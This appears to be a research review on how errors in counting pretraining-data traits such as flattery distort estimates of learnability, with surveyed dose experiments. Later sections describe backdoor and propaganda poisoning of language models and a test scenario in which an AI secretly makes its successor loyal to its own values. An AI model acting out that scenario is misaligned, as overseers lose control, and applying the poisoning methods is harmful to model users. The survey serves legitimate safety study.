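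The correction may leave some error. For 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, Visokay and colleagues still estimate that 0.8% to 4.9% of pages contained AI text, depending on how well linked the sites were. These figures could reflect older text generators, but false positives seem at least as likely. An error of a few percentage points matters little to the 2026 estimate but could account for nearly all the AI text detected in an early corpus.

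The share depends heavily on when the pages were crawled. Visokay and colleagues found that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Counting back from 24% at these rates gives about 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023. DCLM's pages end around the start of this growth, while Dolma 3's run to December 2024. Dolma 3 also includes many older pages, so its share before filtering should be below 11%. Its quality filter may then have raised the share, because the developers trained the filter partly on chatbot conversations.

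These percentages estimate how many pages an AI wrote or edited, not how often AIs describe themselves. A chatbot's page about dental crowns, for example, may never mention the chatbot. The detectors also aren't expected to flag human-written fiction in which robots describe themselves. To estimate self-description, an analyst would have to label a sample of the machine-written pages for first-person statements by an AI, and a separate sample of the fiction.

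### Models that name the wrong developer

Some models describe themselves as another company's product. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models, including one from Ai2, named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models misidentifying themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) suggests that a model may claim OpenAI made it because its training data contains many references to OpenAI.

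Those references could be chatbot replies that people pasted into web pages, or news articles that associate AI assistants with OpenAI. Or developers may have used an OpenAI model to write their instruction data and failed to remove its statements about itself. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the finished model's wrong answer alone. Because Ai2 publishes its training data, they could search the data from each training stage separately for sentences such as "I was created by OpenAI".

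Researchers should also separately count identity data that a developer has deliberately added. Suppose the crawled pages in a corpus contain 3,000 statements in which a chatbot names its developer. The model's developer then writes 500 conversations that teach it its own name and includes each one 20 times. The corpus now has 13,000 such statements, but 77% of them come from the developer's decision and are not evidence about the web. A later crawl would change only the count from crawled pages. Developers may also add such conversations late in training, in the same format that users will see, so the model could learn more from each of them than from a reply pasted into a forum.

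## How does the choice of proxy bias comparisons of frequency and learnability?

Learnability is how much exposure a model needs before it reliably shows a fact or disposition. To compare items, a researcher plots how well a model has learned each one against how often it occurs in the training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this for facts, treating correct recall as a function of how many times the model has encountered the fact. An error in the count shifts an item along the frequency axis. Researchers usually count facts and dispositions with different instruments, so the errors may differ, and a disposition can look easier or harder to learn than it is.

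### How researchers count facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by running an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to, on 2.1 terabytes of text. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

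Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, an open web corpus, removing about 30% of it. They then compared a model trained on the remaining text with one trained on the full corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, because both models did badly on those.

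A count of documents that mention Dante, whether or not they mention the answer, also correlates with accuracy, but mainly because people who are mentioned often appear more often alongside everything else. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, counts of either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy. A topic proxy for a disposition could likewise seem to predict learning across a whole corpus but fail to predict it among topics where the disposition itself is rare.

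In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched OLMo's roughly 2 trillion tokens of training data, in the sequences the model received, for about 10,000 names. They counted how often each pair of names had appeared together by the time each version of the model was saved.

They compared these counts with how well a single linear transformation could turn a model's activations for the first item of each pair in a relation, such as a country, into those for the second, such as its largest city. The transformation worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. These thresholds held regardless of when in training a model reached them.

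The thresholds don't measure how many exposures a model needs to recall a fact. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues also say they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require repeating pretraining with altered data.

### How accurate the fact counts are

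Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information, so the precision of the count is about 33% by a strict standard and 60% by a lenient one. They discarded questions with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably failed. That is reasonable for well-known trivia, but an analyst who did the same with dispositions would discard every disposition that had no matches for its phrase list.

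*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured the accuracy of several ways of finding mentions of an entity (a person, place or thing) in Wikipedia. The best method combined Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. At least 97% of the passages it found were relevant, even for entities with many mentions. With a case-sensitive search for the full name, the relevant share fell to 84% as the number of retrieved passages grew. It fell to 27% with a search that ignored capitalization and included other names, because a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. In this comparison, adding other names to improve recall did more harm than good. A language model judged which passages were relevant. Results may be worse on web pages without Wikipedia's links.

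Merullo and colleagues compared their counts with those from a tool that searches whole documents. The two sets of counts correlated at 0.99, although the document counts were slightly higher because some pairs of names were too far apart to fall in the same training sequence. Counting by document rather than by sequence therefore made little difference to their results. The correlation is weaker evidence of how many mentions both counts missed, since both depend on matching the written names.

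Recall may also be lower for rare facts. *LLMAEL* (2024) reports that entity linkers tend to do worse on rare entities than on common ones. In *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), one of the best linkers found only about 15% of the little-known entities. Scanning errors in old documents caused some of the failures, so a linker may do better on modern web pages.

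Even for facts, results depend on what the researcher counts. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) used counts of short token sequences from each question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On general-knowledge questions, a correctly answered question had a higher count than a wrongly answered one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions about a supplied passage, the question's counts did not predict correctness, but the answer's frequency predicted it strongly. These results look much weaker than those of Kandpal and colleagues partly because individual answers are harder to predict than averages over 500 or more questions.

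Counts of how often two terms appear together become less reliable when the target is not a fact. When Merullo and colleagues tested eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and their measure of linearity was 0.42, compared with 0.82 for facts. They warn that these counts may not track how often a text expresses the relation. For example, a text can make clear what historians do without using both "researching history" and "historian". Flattery is even less tied to a fixed pair of terms.

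### A fact and a style compared

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus state a fact, 1,000,000 use a flattering style, and a model learns both equally well. A search for the fact finds 8,000 documents. A list of marker phrases for flattery finds 20,000, and a topic proxy that counts every page with a comment section finds 30,000,000.

| What the researcher counts | True documents | Documents found | Found ÷ true | Apparent ratio of style to fact |
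|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, by name search | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 | |
| Flattery, by marker phrases | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Flattery, by topic proxy | 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 30 | 3,750 |

The model needed 100 times as many documents to learn flattery as to learn the fact. A researcher who relies on marker phrases would estimate this ratio at 2.5 and might conclude that models learn styles almost as easily as facts. One who relies on the topic proxy would estimate it at 3,750 and might conclude that models learn styles extremely slowly.

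The number of documents an instrument finds is the true number multiplied by its recall and divided by its precision. If 75% of the marker-phrase hits are really flattery, the phrases have a recall of 1.5%, and 0.015/0.75 is 0.02. If the comment pages include 800,000 of the flattering documents, the topic proxy has a recall of 80% and a precision of 2.7%, so it finds 30 times too many. The apparent ratio is then

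apparent ratio = true ratio × (found ÷ true for the style) / (found ÷ true for the fact)

For the marker phrases, this is 100 × 0.02/0.8 = 2.5. If both instruments' counts were the same multiple of the true count, the errors would cancel.

### What the errors do to a fitted line

With many items, a researcher can fit a line instead of comparing two counts. Suppose a model's score on each item depends on the item's true count as follows:

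score = a + b × log₁₀(true count)

The slope, b, is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. If an instrument finds k times the true count for every item, the formula becomes

score = (a − b × log₁₀ k) + b × log₁₀(found count)

A constant multiplicative error shifts the intercept but doesn't change the slope. If the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in frequency, which is close to the gain for BLOOM, marker phrases that find 2% of the true occurrences raise the line by 17 points. This wouldn't affect a comparison among styles if the phrases found 2% for every style.

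In practice the percentage varies from item to item. If the variation is random, it flattens the line. Let x be the logarithm of the true count and e a random error unrelated to either x or the score, so that the researcher observes x + e. The fitted slope is the covariance between the observed values and the score, divided by the variance of the observed values. The error adds nothing to the covariance on average, but it adds its own variance to the denominator:

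fitted slope = b × var(x) / (var(x) + var(e))

If the standard deviation is 1 for the true values and 0.75 for the error, the measured slope is 1/(1 + 0.5625), or 0.64, times the true slope, so a true slope of 10 points appears to be 6.4. Statisticians call this attenuation. On this log10 scale, an error with a standard deviation of 0.75 means that a count is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 5.6, which seems modest for a phrase list.

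Attenuation can greatly inflate a forecast of how many documents it takes to raise a score. At the true slope, raising a score by 30 points takes 1,000 times as many documents. At the attenuated slope of 6.4, it would seem to take about 49,000 times as many.

The formula doesn't apply if the error depends on how common an item is. Suppose a search finds 15 of the 100 documents that contain one fact and 80,000 of the 100,000 that contain another. The ratio between the counts is then too large, so a true slope of 10 appears to be about 8. False hits can have the opposite effect. If the search finds every relevant document but adds 1,000 irrelevant ones to each count, the totals are 1,100 and 101,000. Their ratio is too small, so the slope appears to be about 15.

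### How unequal errors create a false gap

Suppose that facts and styles are equally easy to learn, so they all lie on the same line with a slope of 10. The researcher uses name searches for facts, which find 80% of the true count, and marker phrases for styles, which find 2%. At the same found count, styles will score about 16 points higher than facts, because their true counts are 40 times as high. If the researcher uses the topic proxy for styles instead, styles will score about 16 points lower than facts. Collecting more facts and styles would make either false gap look more statistically certain.

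Random error can also produce a false difference in slopes. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.2 for facts and 0.75 for styles, the slope appears to be 9.6 for facts and 6.4 for styles. The researcher might conclude that additional exposure has less effect on styles. The apparent slope for styles would fall to 3.1 if their true frequencies also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This could easily happen if the researcher chose only a few fairly common styles.

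Even equal random error can create an apparent gap in learnability when one group is more common than the other. Suppose the styles are on average 100 times as common as the facts, so they score 20 points higher. If the error in both groups reduces the slope to 6.4 points per tenfold increase in frequency, a regression that adjusts for frequency will attribute only 12.8 points to frequency over the two tenfold increases between the groups. The remaining 7.2 points will look like evidence that models learn styles more easily.

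### Mismatched units

The true ratio of 100 in the example is a ratio of documents. If each document about the fact states it in one 20-token sentence and each flattering document contains 50 tokens of flattery, the corpus has 200,000 tokens about the fact and 50 million tokens of flattery, a token ratio of 250. If the disposition were instead a formal tone that ran through whole documents of 1,000 tokens, the token ratio would be 5,000.

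None of these ratios is wrong, but a study has to use the same unit for both items. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts words as occurring together only if they are in the same sentence, and splits sentences longer than 20 words. Without the split, words hundreds of words apart in a long stretch without punctuation would count as occurring together, even though they are probably unrelated. That unit suits the link between a year and a verb tense, but it would separate most compliments from the work they praise.

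### Stand-in corpora

A public corpus used in place of a model's closed training data can also distort the counts. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining an unfamiliar term or event in a request to a chatbot would change the verdicts of 13 models that classify such requests as safe or unsafe. They estimated how familiar each request was from the frequency of its rarest word in samples of 10 billion tokens per language from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public web corpora. The explanations changed the models' verdicts more often on requests that contained rare words.

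This is evidence of a general tendency, but the proxy gives every model the same estimated familiarity with a given request, whatever its developer trained it on. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring each model's knowledge directly. They also found that a word's frequency can be misleading if the word has acquired a new meaning. The name "LeBron" is frequent in the corpus, but one request used it as a sexual euphemism, and explaining that meaning changed 38% of the verdicts.

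Small samples also make rare words look absent. A word that occurs once per 20 billion tokens will probably be missing from a sample of 10 billion, but it would occur about 500 times in a training corpus of 10 trillion.

Researchers sometimes use a proxy corpus even for an open model. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) studied how Olmo 3 represents phrases like "pick up", but took the frequencies from Dolma 1.7 because infini-gram had no index of Dolma 3. They argue that the relative frequencies of such phrases are unlikely to differ much between the two corpora. That is plausible for ordinary English verbs but would be a poor assumption for AI self-description, which probably became much more common on the web after the release of ChatGPT.

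Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a smaller public corpus, to the size of GPT-3's training data. This multiplies every count by the same number, which only shifts the intercept. The slope will be wrong if GPT-3's data contains a different mix of subjects, and the researchers warn readers about this uncertainty.

### Topics that are easier to learn

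Items can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B and finds that the counts correlate with land area at 0.62. A model asked which of two countries is larger can do fairly well by choosing the one that appeared more often in its training data, without having learned either area. Its high score on common countries would reflect this shortcut, but a researcher could mistake it for knowledge of geography.

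In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered 48% of general questions about popular entities but only 16% of questions about popular entities in academia. Academic facts may be harder to learn, but popular academics may also appear less often in training data than popular entities in other fields. A popularity ranking within each field can't separate these explanations.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions with few relevant documents were harder in general. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on those questions, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain why models do worse on them. This check has no obvious equivalent for flattery, because a flattering passage contains no correct answer for people to find.

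The form of each mention also matters. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts mentioned more than 1,000 times, those their own model answered correctly had a higher share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. If models learn less from indirect mentions, counting them the same as direct ones will make the facts they convey look harder to learn. A model might also learn less from subtle flattery than from open flattery, in which case equal counts of the two would provide unequal amounts of practice.

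### Unequal tests of learning

The vertical axis of the plot can also be biased. A researcher might test facts with open questions, where guessing rarely works, and test flattery with a choice between two replies, where guessing succeeds half the time. Suppose the model scores 40% on facts and 70% on flattery. Correcting the flattery score for guessing gives (70 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 40%, the same as the score on facts. Without this correction, the 30-point difference would look like the effect of 1,000 times as much text, at a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in text.

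Examples in the prompt may also help with one task more than another. Kandpal and colleagues gave the model four solved questions before each test question, and Merullo and colleagues usually gave it five. Solved questions about other people don't reveal where Dante was born, but five flattering replies would show the model how to flatter, and its next reply might just imitate them.

Gottesman and colleagues count a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one question about it, which also makes facts with more questions look easier to learn. If the model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, a fact with three questions has a 66% chance of being counted as learned.

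The timing of the test also biases these comparisons. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) follows models as they continue training on new documents. How often an entity had appeared in earlier training was the best predictor of whether the model ever learned the updated facts about it. But even for common entities, performance improved in the early passes through the documents and then declined. A model tested only at the end of training might therefore appear never to have learned a fact that it would have answered correctly at its peak.

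### Remedies and their limits

Using one instrument for every item removes some of the difference in error between items. A researcher could give the same LLM judge a definition of each fact and each style, then have it label the same documents. But a fact that appears in 10,000 of Dolma's 4.37 billion documents is in only one of every 437,000, so a random sample of 200,000 would probably contain none. The researcher would have to search for documents that might contain the fact. The judge may also be better at recognizing a birthplace than a compliment, so the researcher would still need to estimate its error rates for each item separately.

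Using several proxies can put bounds on the true ratio. In the flattery example, 15,000 of the marker-phrase hits are real, so the corpus contains at least that many flattering documents. The 30,000,000 comment pages aren't an upper bound, because other pages can contain flattery too. Suppose labeled samples of the flagged and unflagged documents put the number of flattering documents between 650,000 and 2,000,000. If the name search for the fact makes no false matches and has a recall of 70% to 90%, the fact is in about 8,900 to 11,400 documents. The ratio of flattering documents to documents containing the fact is then between about 57 and 225. This range is wide, but it excludes both 2.5 and 3,750.

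An errors-in-variables correction reverses attenuation by dividing the fitted slope by the fraction that reduced it. Here, 6.4/0.64 recovers the true slope of 10. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.64, so the result is less certain than the original estimate appeared to be. If the researcher knows only that the fraction is between 0.5 and 0.8, the corrected slope could be anywhere from 8 to 12.8.

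One way to make the correction without knowing the size of the error is to count every item with two instruments:

corrected slope = cov(second count, score) / cov(second count, first count)

Both counts here are logarithms. If the two instruments make independent errors, the errors disappear from both covariances on average, and the ratio is b × var(x) / var(x) = b. Independence is hard to achieve. A phrase list and a classifier trained on chatbot replies would both miss old-fashioned flattery, so the correction would be too small. The two fact counts that Merullo and colleagues compared correlate at 0.99, which would imply almost no error, but they probably miss many of the same mentions. Detectors built from the model under study are a further problem because their errors depend on how well the model has learned each trait.

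None of this corrects for a constant difference between instruments. A regression can include a separate intercept for styles, but that intercept combines any real difference in learnability with the difference between the instruments. Only labels that show what share of each item's occurrences each instrument detects can separate the two.

If the labels are too few for that, the researcher can report how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, the marker phrases found at least 15,000 flattering documents, and the name search found 8,000 documents that state the fact. The claim that flattery needs more documents than the fact therefore holds unless the name search missed nearly half of the relevant documents. The stronger claim that flattery needs at least 50 times as many depends entirely on the labeled samples. A useful sensitivity range comes from error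 rates that labelers have measured on similar text, because a range that the researcher simply chooses can be narrow enough to leave any conclusion unchanged.

### Is rank order enough?

Exact counts may be unnecessary for testing whether models learn common traits better than rare ones. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items, so errors in the counts don't affect it unless they change the order. There is some evidence that the order is stable. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

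However, the same entity linker produced all five rankings, so the high correlations show that the corpora cover similar subjects, not that the linker ranked the questions correctly.

Facts are also probably easier to rank than dispositions, because their frequencies vary so widely. Most of the trivia questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Suppose each count has an independent, normally distributed random error with the standard deviation of 0.75 used earlier. Two items will then be ranked in the wrong order about 0.25% of the time if their true counts differ by a factor of 1,000, 17% of the time if they differ by a factor of 10, and 39% of the time if they differ by a factor of 2. If flattery, deference and boasting are within a factor of 10 of one another, their measured order will often be wrong.

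A proxy whose recall differs between dispositions can also consistently rank their frequencies in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000,000 documents contain flattery and 100,000 contain AI self-description. A search for marker phrases finds 2% of the flattery and 60% of the self-description, since chatbots use stock formulas. The counts are 20,000 and 60,000, so self-description looks three times as common as flattery when it is actually a tenth as common. If models learn flattery better, a researcher using these counts will wrongly conclude that they learned the rarer disposition more easily.

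Ranking traits correctly by frequency is enough to show that models tend to learn common traits better, but not to estimate how many more examples a style needs than a fact. A developer also can't use ranks to predict how much a model's flattery would fall if half of the flattering documents were removed, because that depends on the slope of the relationship between frequency and learning.

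## Can training experiments with a known dose replace the count?

Researchers who add trait-bearing text to a corpus know how much they added, so a tagger's errors can't affect that figure. They train models on data that differs only in the dose, the amount of such text added or removed, and then compare the models' behavior. Any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the change in the data, which a correlation between behavior and the trait's natural frequency can't establish.

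If researchers add flattering letters to a corpus, the model also sees more letters and more text overall. To isolate the effect of flattery, they can replace an equal amount of ordinary text, which keeps the total fixed, and train another model on letters without flattery to see what letters do on their own. Gandhi and colleagues used a control set for this purpose in their experiment on reasoning habits.

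### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran such an experiment on pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received this data unfiltered, and another received the same amount of data without the text that their AI blocklist flagged. Other models received the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the tokens) in which AIs choose either misaligned or aligned actions.

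The test consisted of 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the AI designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources and 1,503 from textbook chapters. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article-based questions.

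Tice and colleagues also tested smaller doses late in training. Some models received about 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining only. Others received them after midtraining, in a final billion tokens split evenly between synthetic documents and repeated midtraining data.

| Training data | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices, article-based | Misaligned choices, textbook-based |
|---|---|---|---|
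| Unfiltered | None | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | None | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned-AI documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% |
| Aligned-AI documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% |
| Aligned-AI documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% |

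Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Their standard errors, mostly one or two percentage points, reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. But the fall from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be an accident of one run, because aligned-AI documents had a similar effect whenever they were added. The rise from 45% to 51% is less certain, because the textbook-based result didn't change and random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time.

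The late doses had larger effects than the full dose, even though they used one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens. A single prevalence calculated over all the training data would therefore predict these models' behavior badly. The documents added at the end were also far more concentrated, which may have increased their effect. But concentration can't explain the midtraining results, because synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data there too.

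Later training changed some of these results. After Tice and colleagues trained the models as assistants, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 35% of article-based questions with no system prompt. The model that had seen aligned-AI documents throughout did so on 13%. But the model that had seen misaligned-AI documents throughout also did so less often than the unfiltered model, on 27%, so an effect on a base model may reverse in the finished assistant.

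### What the count still decides

The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the rate of misaligned choices on article-based questions fell by 14 points, or about 1.5 points for each percent of the data removed. Adding aligned-AI documents equal to 1% of the data lowered the rate by 36 points, so the added text appears to have had about 24 times as much effect per token as the removed text.

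However, nobody knows how much of that 9.3% concerned how AIs behave. If only 0.5% of the data did, and removing the rest had no effect, then removing that 0.5% changed the rate by 28 points per percent of the data, almost as much as adding text did. The table shows how the comparison depends on how much of the removed text was about AI behavior.

| Share of data really about AI conduct | Points per 1% removed | Strength of aligned-AI documents relative to removed text | Strength of misaligned-AI documents relative to removed text |
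|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.5 | 24 times | 4 times |
| 2% | 7 | 5 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.5% | 28 | 1.3 times | 0.2 times |

For the misaligned-AI documents, even which text had the stronger effect depends on the share. A developer can choose between this blocklist and these aligned-AI documents without knowing the share, because the experiment compared the two directly. But measuring how strongly models respond to natural text about AI requires it.

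The added documents were also more relevant to the test questions than most natural text, such as news articles about chatbots, would be. Tice and colleagues generated them around the test questions, with an average of about 2,800 aligned-AI documents per article-based question, and each document explained why the AI rejected the other action. The large effect on textbook-based questions shows that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions, but the textbook-based questions also concerned AI safety.

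Tice and colleagues also tried adding 881 million tokens of public-domain stories that a model had rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The synthetic documents about high-stakes situations lowered misalignment far more, with fewer tokens. One likely reason is that most of a novel is about other characters and the plot. Researchers can therefore know exactly how many tokens they added without knowing how many times the trait appears in them.

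### Number of documents or share of the corpus

A model's behavior may depend on how many examples it sees rather than on their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) using a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. They inserted documents in which gibberish followed the trigger, and trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more ordinary text.

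At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect changed little even though the share fell by a factor of 22. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each setting. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, so a difference in model size doesn't explain the result.

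If other traits behaved this way, estimating prevalence from a random sample would often be useless. In Dolma, 250 documents are one in every 17 million. An analyst who found no examples among 200,000 random documents couldn't rule out that the whole corpus contains 65,000.

A trigger-bound behavior may be a poor model for flattery, though. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so gibberish follows the trigger 100% of the time, however much ordinary text the corpus contains. Flattery competes with other behavior on the same occasions. If 250 of the 1,000 replies to amateur stories in a corpus are flattering, a model that predicts replies accurately will flatter about 25% of the time. If the same 250 are among a million replies, it will flatter about 0.025% of the time. The number of examples may determine whether a model can learn to flatter, but the rate per occasion determines how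 often it does.

Adding ordinary text can even strengthen a trait that is tied to a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which "Michael" asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete 19th-century name. When Qwen3-8B then answered general questions from Michael, only 8% of its replies sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other people ask and get modern bird names raised this to 72%, while replies to people with other names rarely changed. The modern examples apparently taught the model to associate the old style with Michael instead of with birds.

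In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried to make a model answer Michael in German, keeping the training set at 30,000 examples and varying the share associated with the trait. German replies to Michael peaked at 59% when that share was 30%, and fell to zero when it was 100%. The number of examples and their share aren't enough to predict these results without information about the other text. A general tendency to flatter has no cue like the name "Michael" to distinguish it from other text, so adding frank replies would probably weaken it.

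In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a preference without a trigger phrase. They inserted questions and answers that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model preferred new statements favoring the same company. Because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, readers can calculate the absolute dose and compare models that received similar doses.

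| Approximate dose in tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | 65M parameters, 0.01% of data: +9.5 points | 709M parameters, 0.001% of data: +11.1 points |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150M parameters, 0.01% of data: +16.0 points | 1.3B parameters, 0.001% of data: +11.2 points |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M parameters, 0.1% of data: +18.6 points | 709M parameters, 0.01% of data: +17.6 points |
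| 5.2 to 6 million | 150M parameters, 0.1% of data: +20.1 points | 1.3B parameters, 0.01% of data: +18.7 points |

The effects in most rows are similar even though the share differs tenfold, so the number of tokens seems to matter more than the share. But model size also varies within each row, and a larger model might learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of a smaller share. The company names also act somewhat like a trigger, since ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons that favor the competitor. None of these experiments shows whether the number of tokens or their share matters more for a habit as widespread as flattery.

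### Varying the dose of a social trait

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned a finished model, Qwen3-32B, on synthetic news articles, research papers and forum threads that describe most AI users as exploiting others. These documents made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of the training tokens, and the rest was ordinary web text. They trained three models at each dose. At 1%, the models endorsed the claim about users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

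Behavior responded to the dose differently than stated beliefs did. In a trust game, the model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to a stranger. The amount triples, and the stranger may return some of it. Models trained on the 1% dose sent an average of $4.38, and those trained on the 100% dose sent $3.51. A second set of documents, written to avoid describing the AI assistant's own behavior, had the same effect on stated beliefs at 1% but led models to send $5.41. The same dose can therefore appear to have a strong or weak effect depending on the response measured. Kumar and colleagues also kept the total amount of training fixed, so the number of trait-bearing tokens and their share rose together.

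The choice of control can change the direction of an effect. At the full dose, models trained on documents about exploitative users sent less money to strangers than models trained on matching documents about helpful users, but both sent more than the original model. The first comparison is more informative because the two sets of documents have the same tasks, settings and genres.

These experiments also changed sycophancy in a way that a count of flattery would miss, because the training documents described users' motives rather than flattering replies. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models for personal advice, the ones trained on exploitative users were the least likely to validate the user, give vague suggestions or accept the user's assumptions.

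Sometimes changing the dose has little effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested synthetic documents intended to keep a model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learns to cheat on tasks. The documents made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the training set, which implies about 56,000 documents at the highest dose and 1,500 at the lowest. Misalignment stayed above the baseline and rose slightly as the dose fell. Either the smallest dose was already enough for the full effect, or something else in the training caused the effect.

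Researchers can avoid an unknown amount of existing material in the corpus by inventing the subject. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which AI dispatchers assign crews either by a charter or by price. No web page mentions this charter, so the models could learn its rules only from the documents the researchers added, although they had presumably read about fairness and profit in general. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuning on examples where both methods led to the same crew, a model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the methods led to different crews.

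Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. For most settings, they trained only one model. They also tested two rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Replacing examples of AIs following these rules with an equal number of tokens describing the rules reduced the benefit of midtraining, so equal doses of expression and description are not interchangeable.

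A dose in pretraining can also affect what a model learns later. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks with a normal and a misaligned version. When models were later fine-tuned on a narrow misaligned task, the misaligned behavior spread more to other tasks if they had seen more of the misaligned version in pretraining. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. A test before fine-tuning could have missed this effect.

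### Working back to the natural amount

The effect of an added dose depends on how much of the trait the corpus already contains. Suppose a model's flattery score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in flattering text, and researchers add flattery equal to 0.1% of the corpus. If 1% of the corpus is already flattering, the total rises by a tenth and the score by only 0.4 points. If 0.01% is, the total becomes 11 times as large and the score rises by 10.4 points. Researchers who compared two traits with these starting frequencies, but assumed they were equally common, would conclude that one was far easier to learn even if the traits differed only in frequency.

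In principle, researchers could use a dose to estimate the natural amount. Chemists do something similar when they add a known quantity of copper to a sample and see how much the instrument's reading changes. For a trait, the calculation would be

natural amount = dose × effect of removing the natural text / effect of adding the dose

Tice and colleagues' results show why this doesn't work well for models. On article-based questions, removing natural text about AI changed the rate by 14 points, and adding misaligned-AI documents equal to 1% of the data changed it by 6 points. The estimate is therefore 1% × 14/6, or 2.3% of the data. The dose at the end of training was about 0.09% of all the data but raised the rate by 29 points, which gives an estimate of 0.04%. On textbook-based questions, the dose spread throughout training had no effect, so the formula divides by zero.

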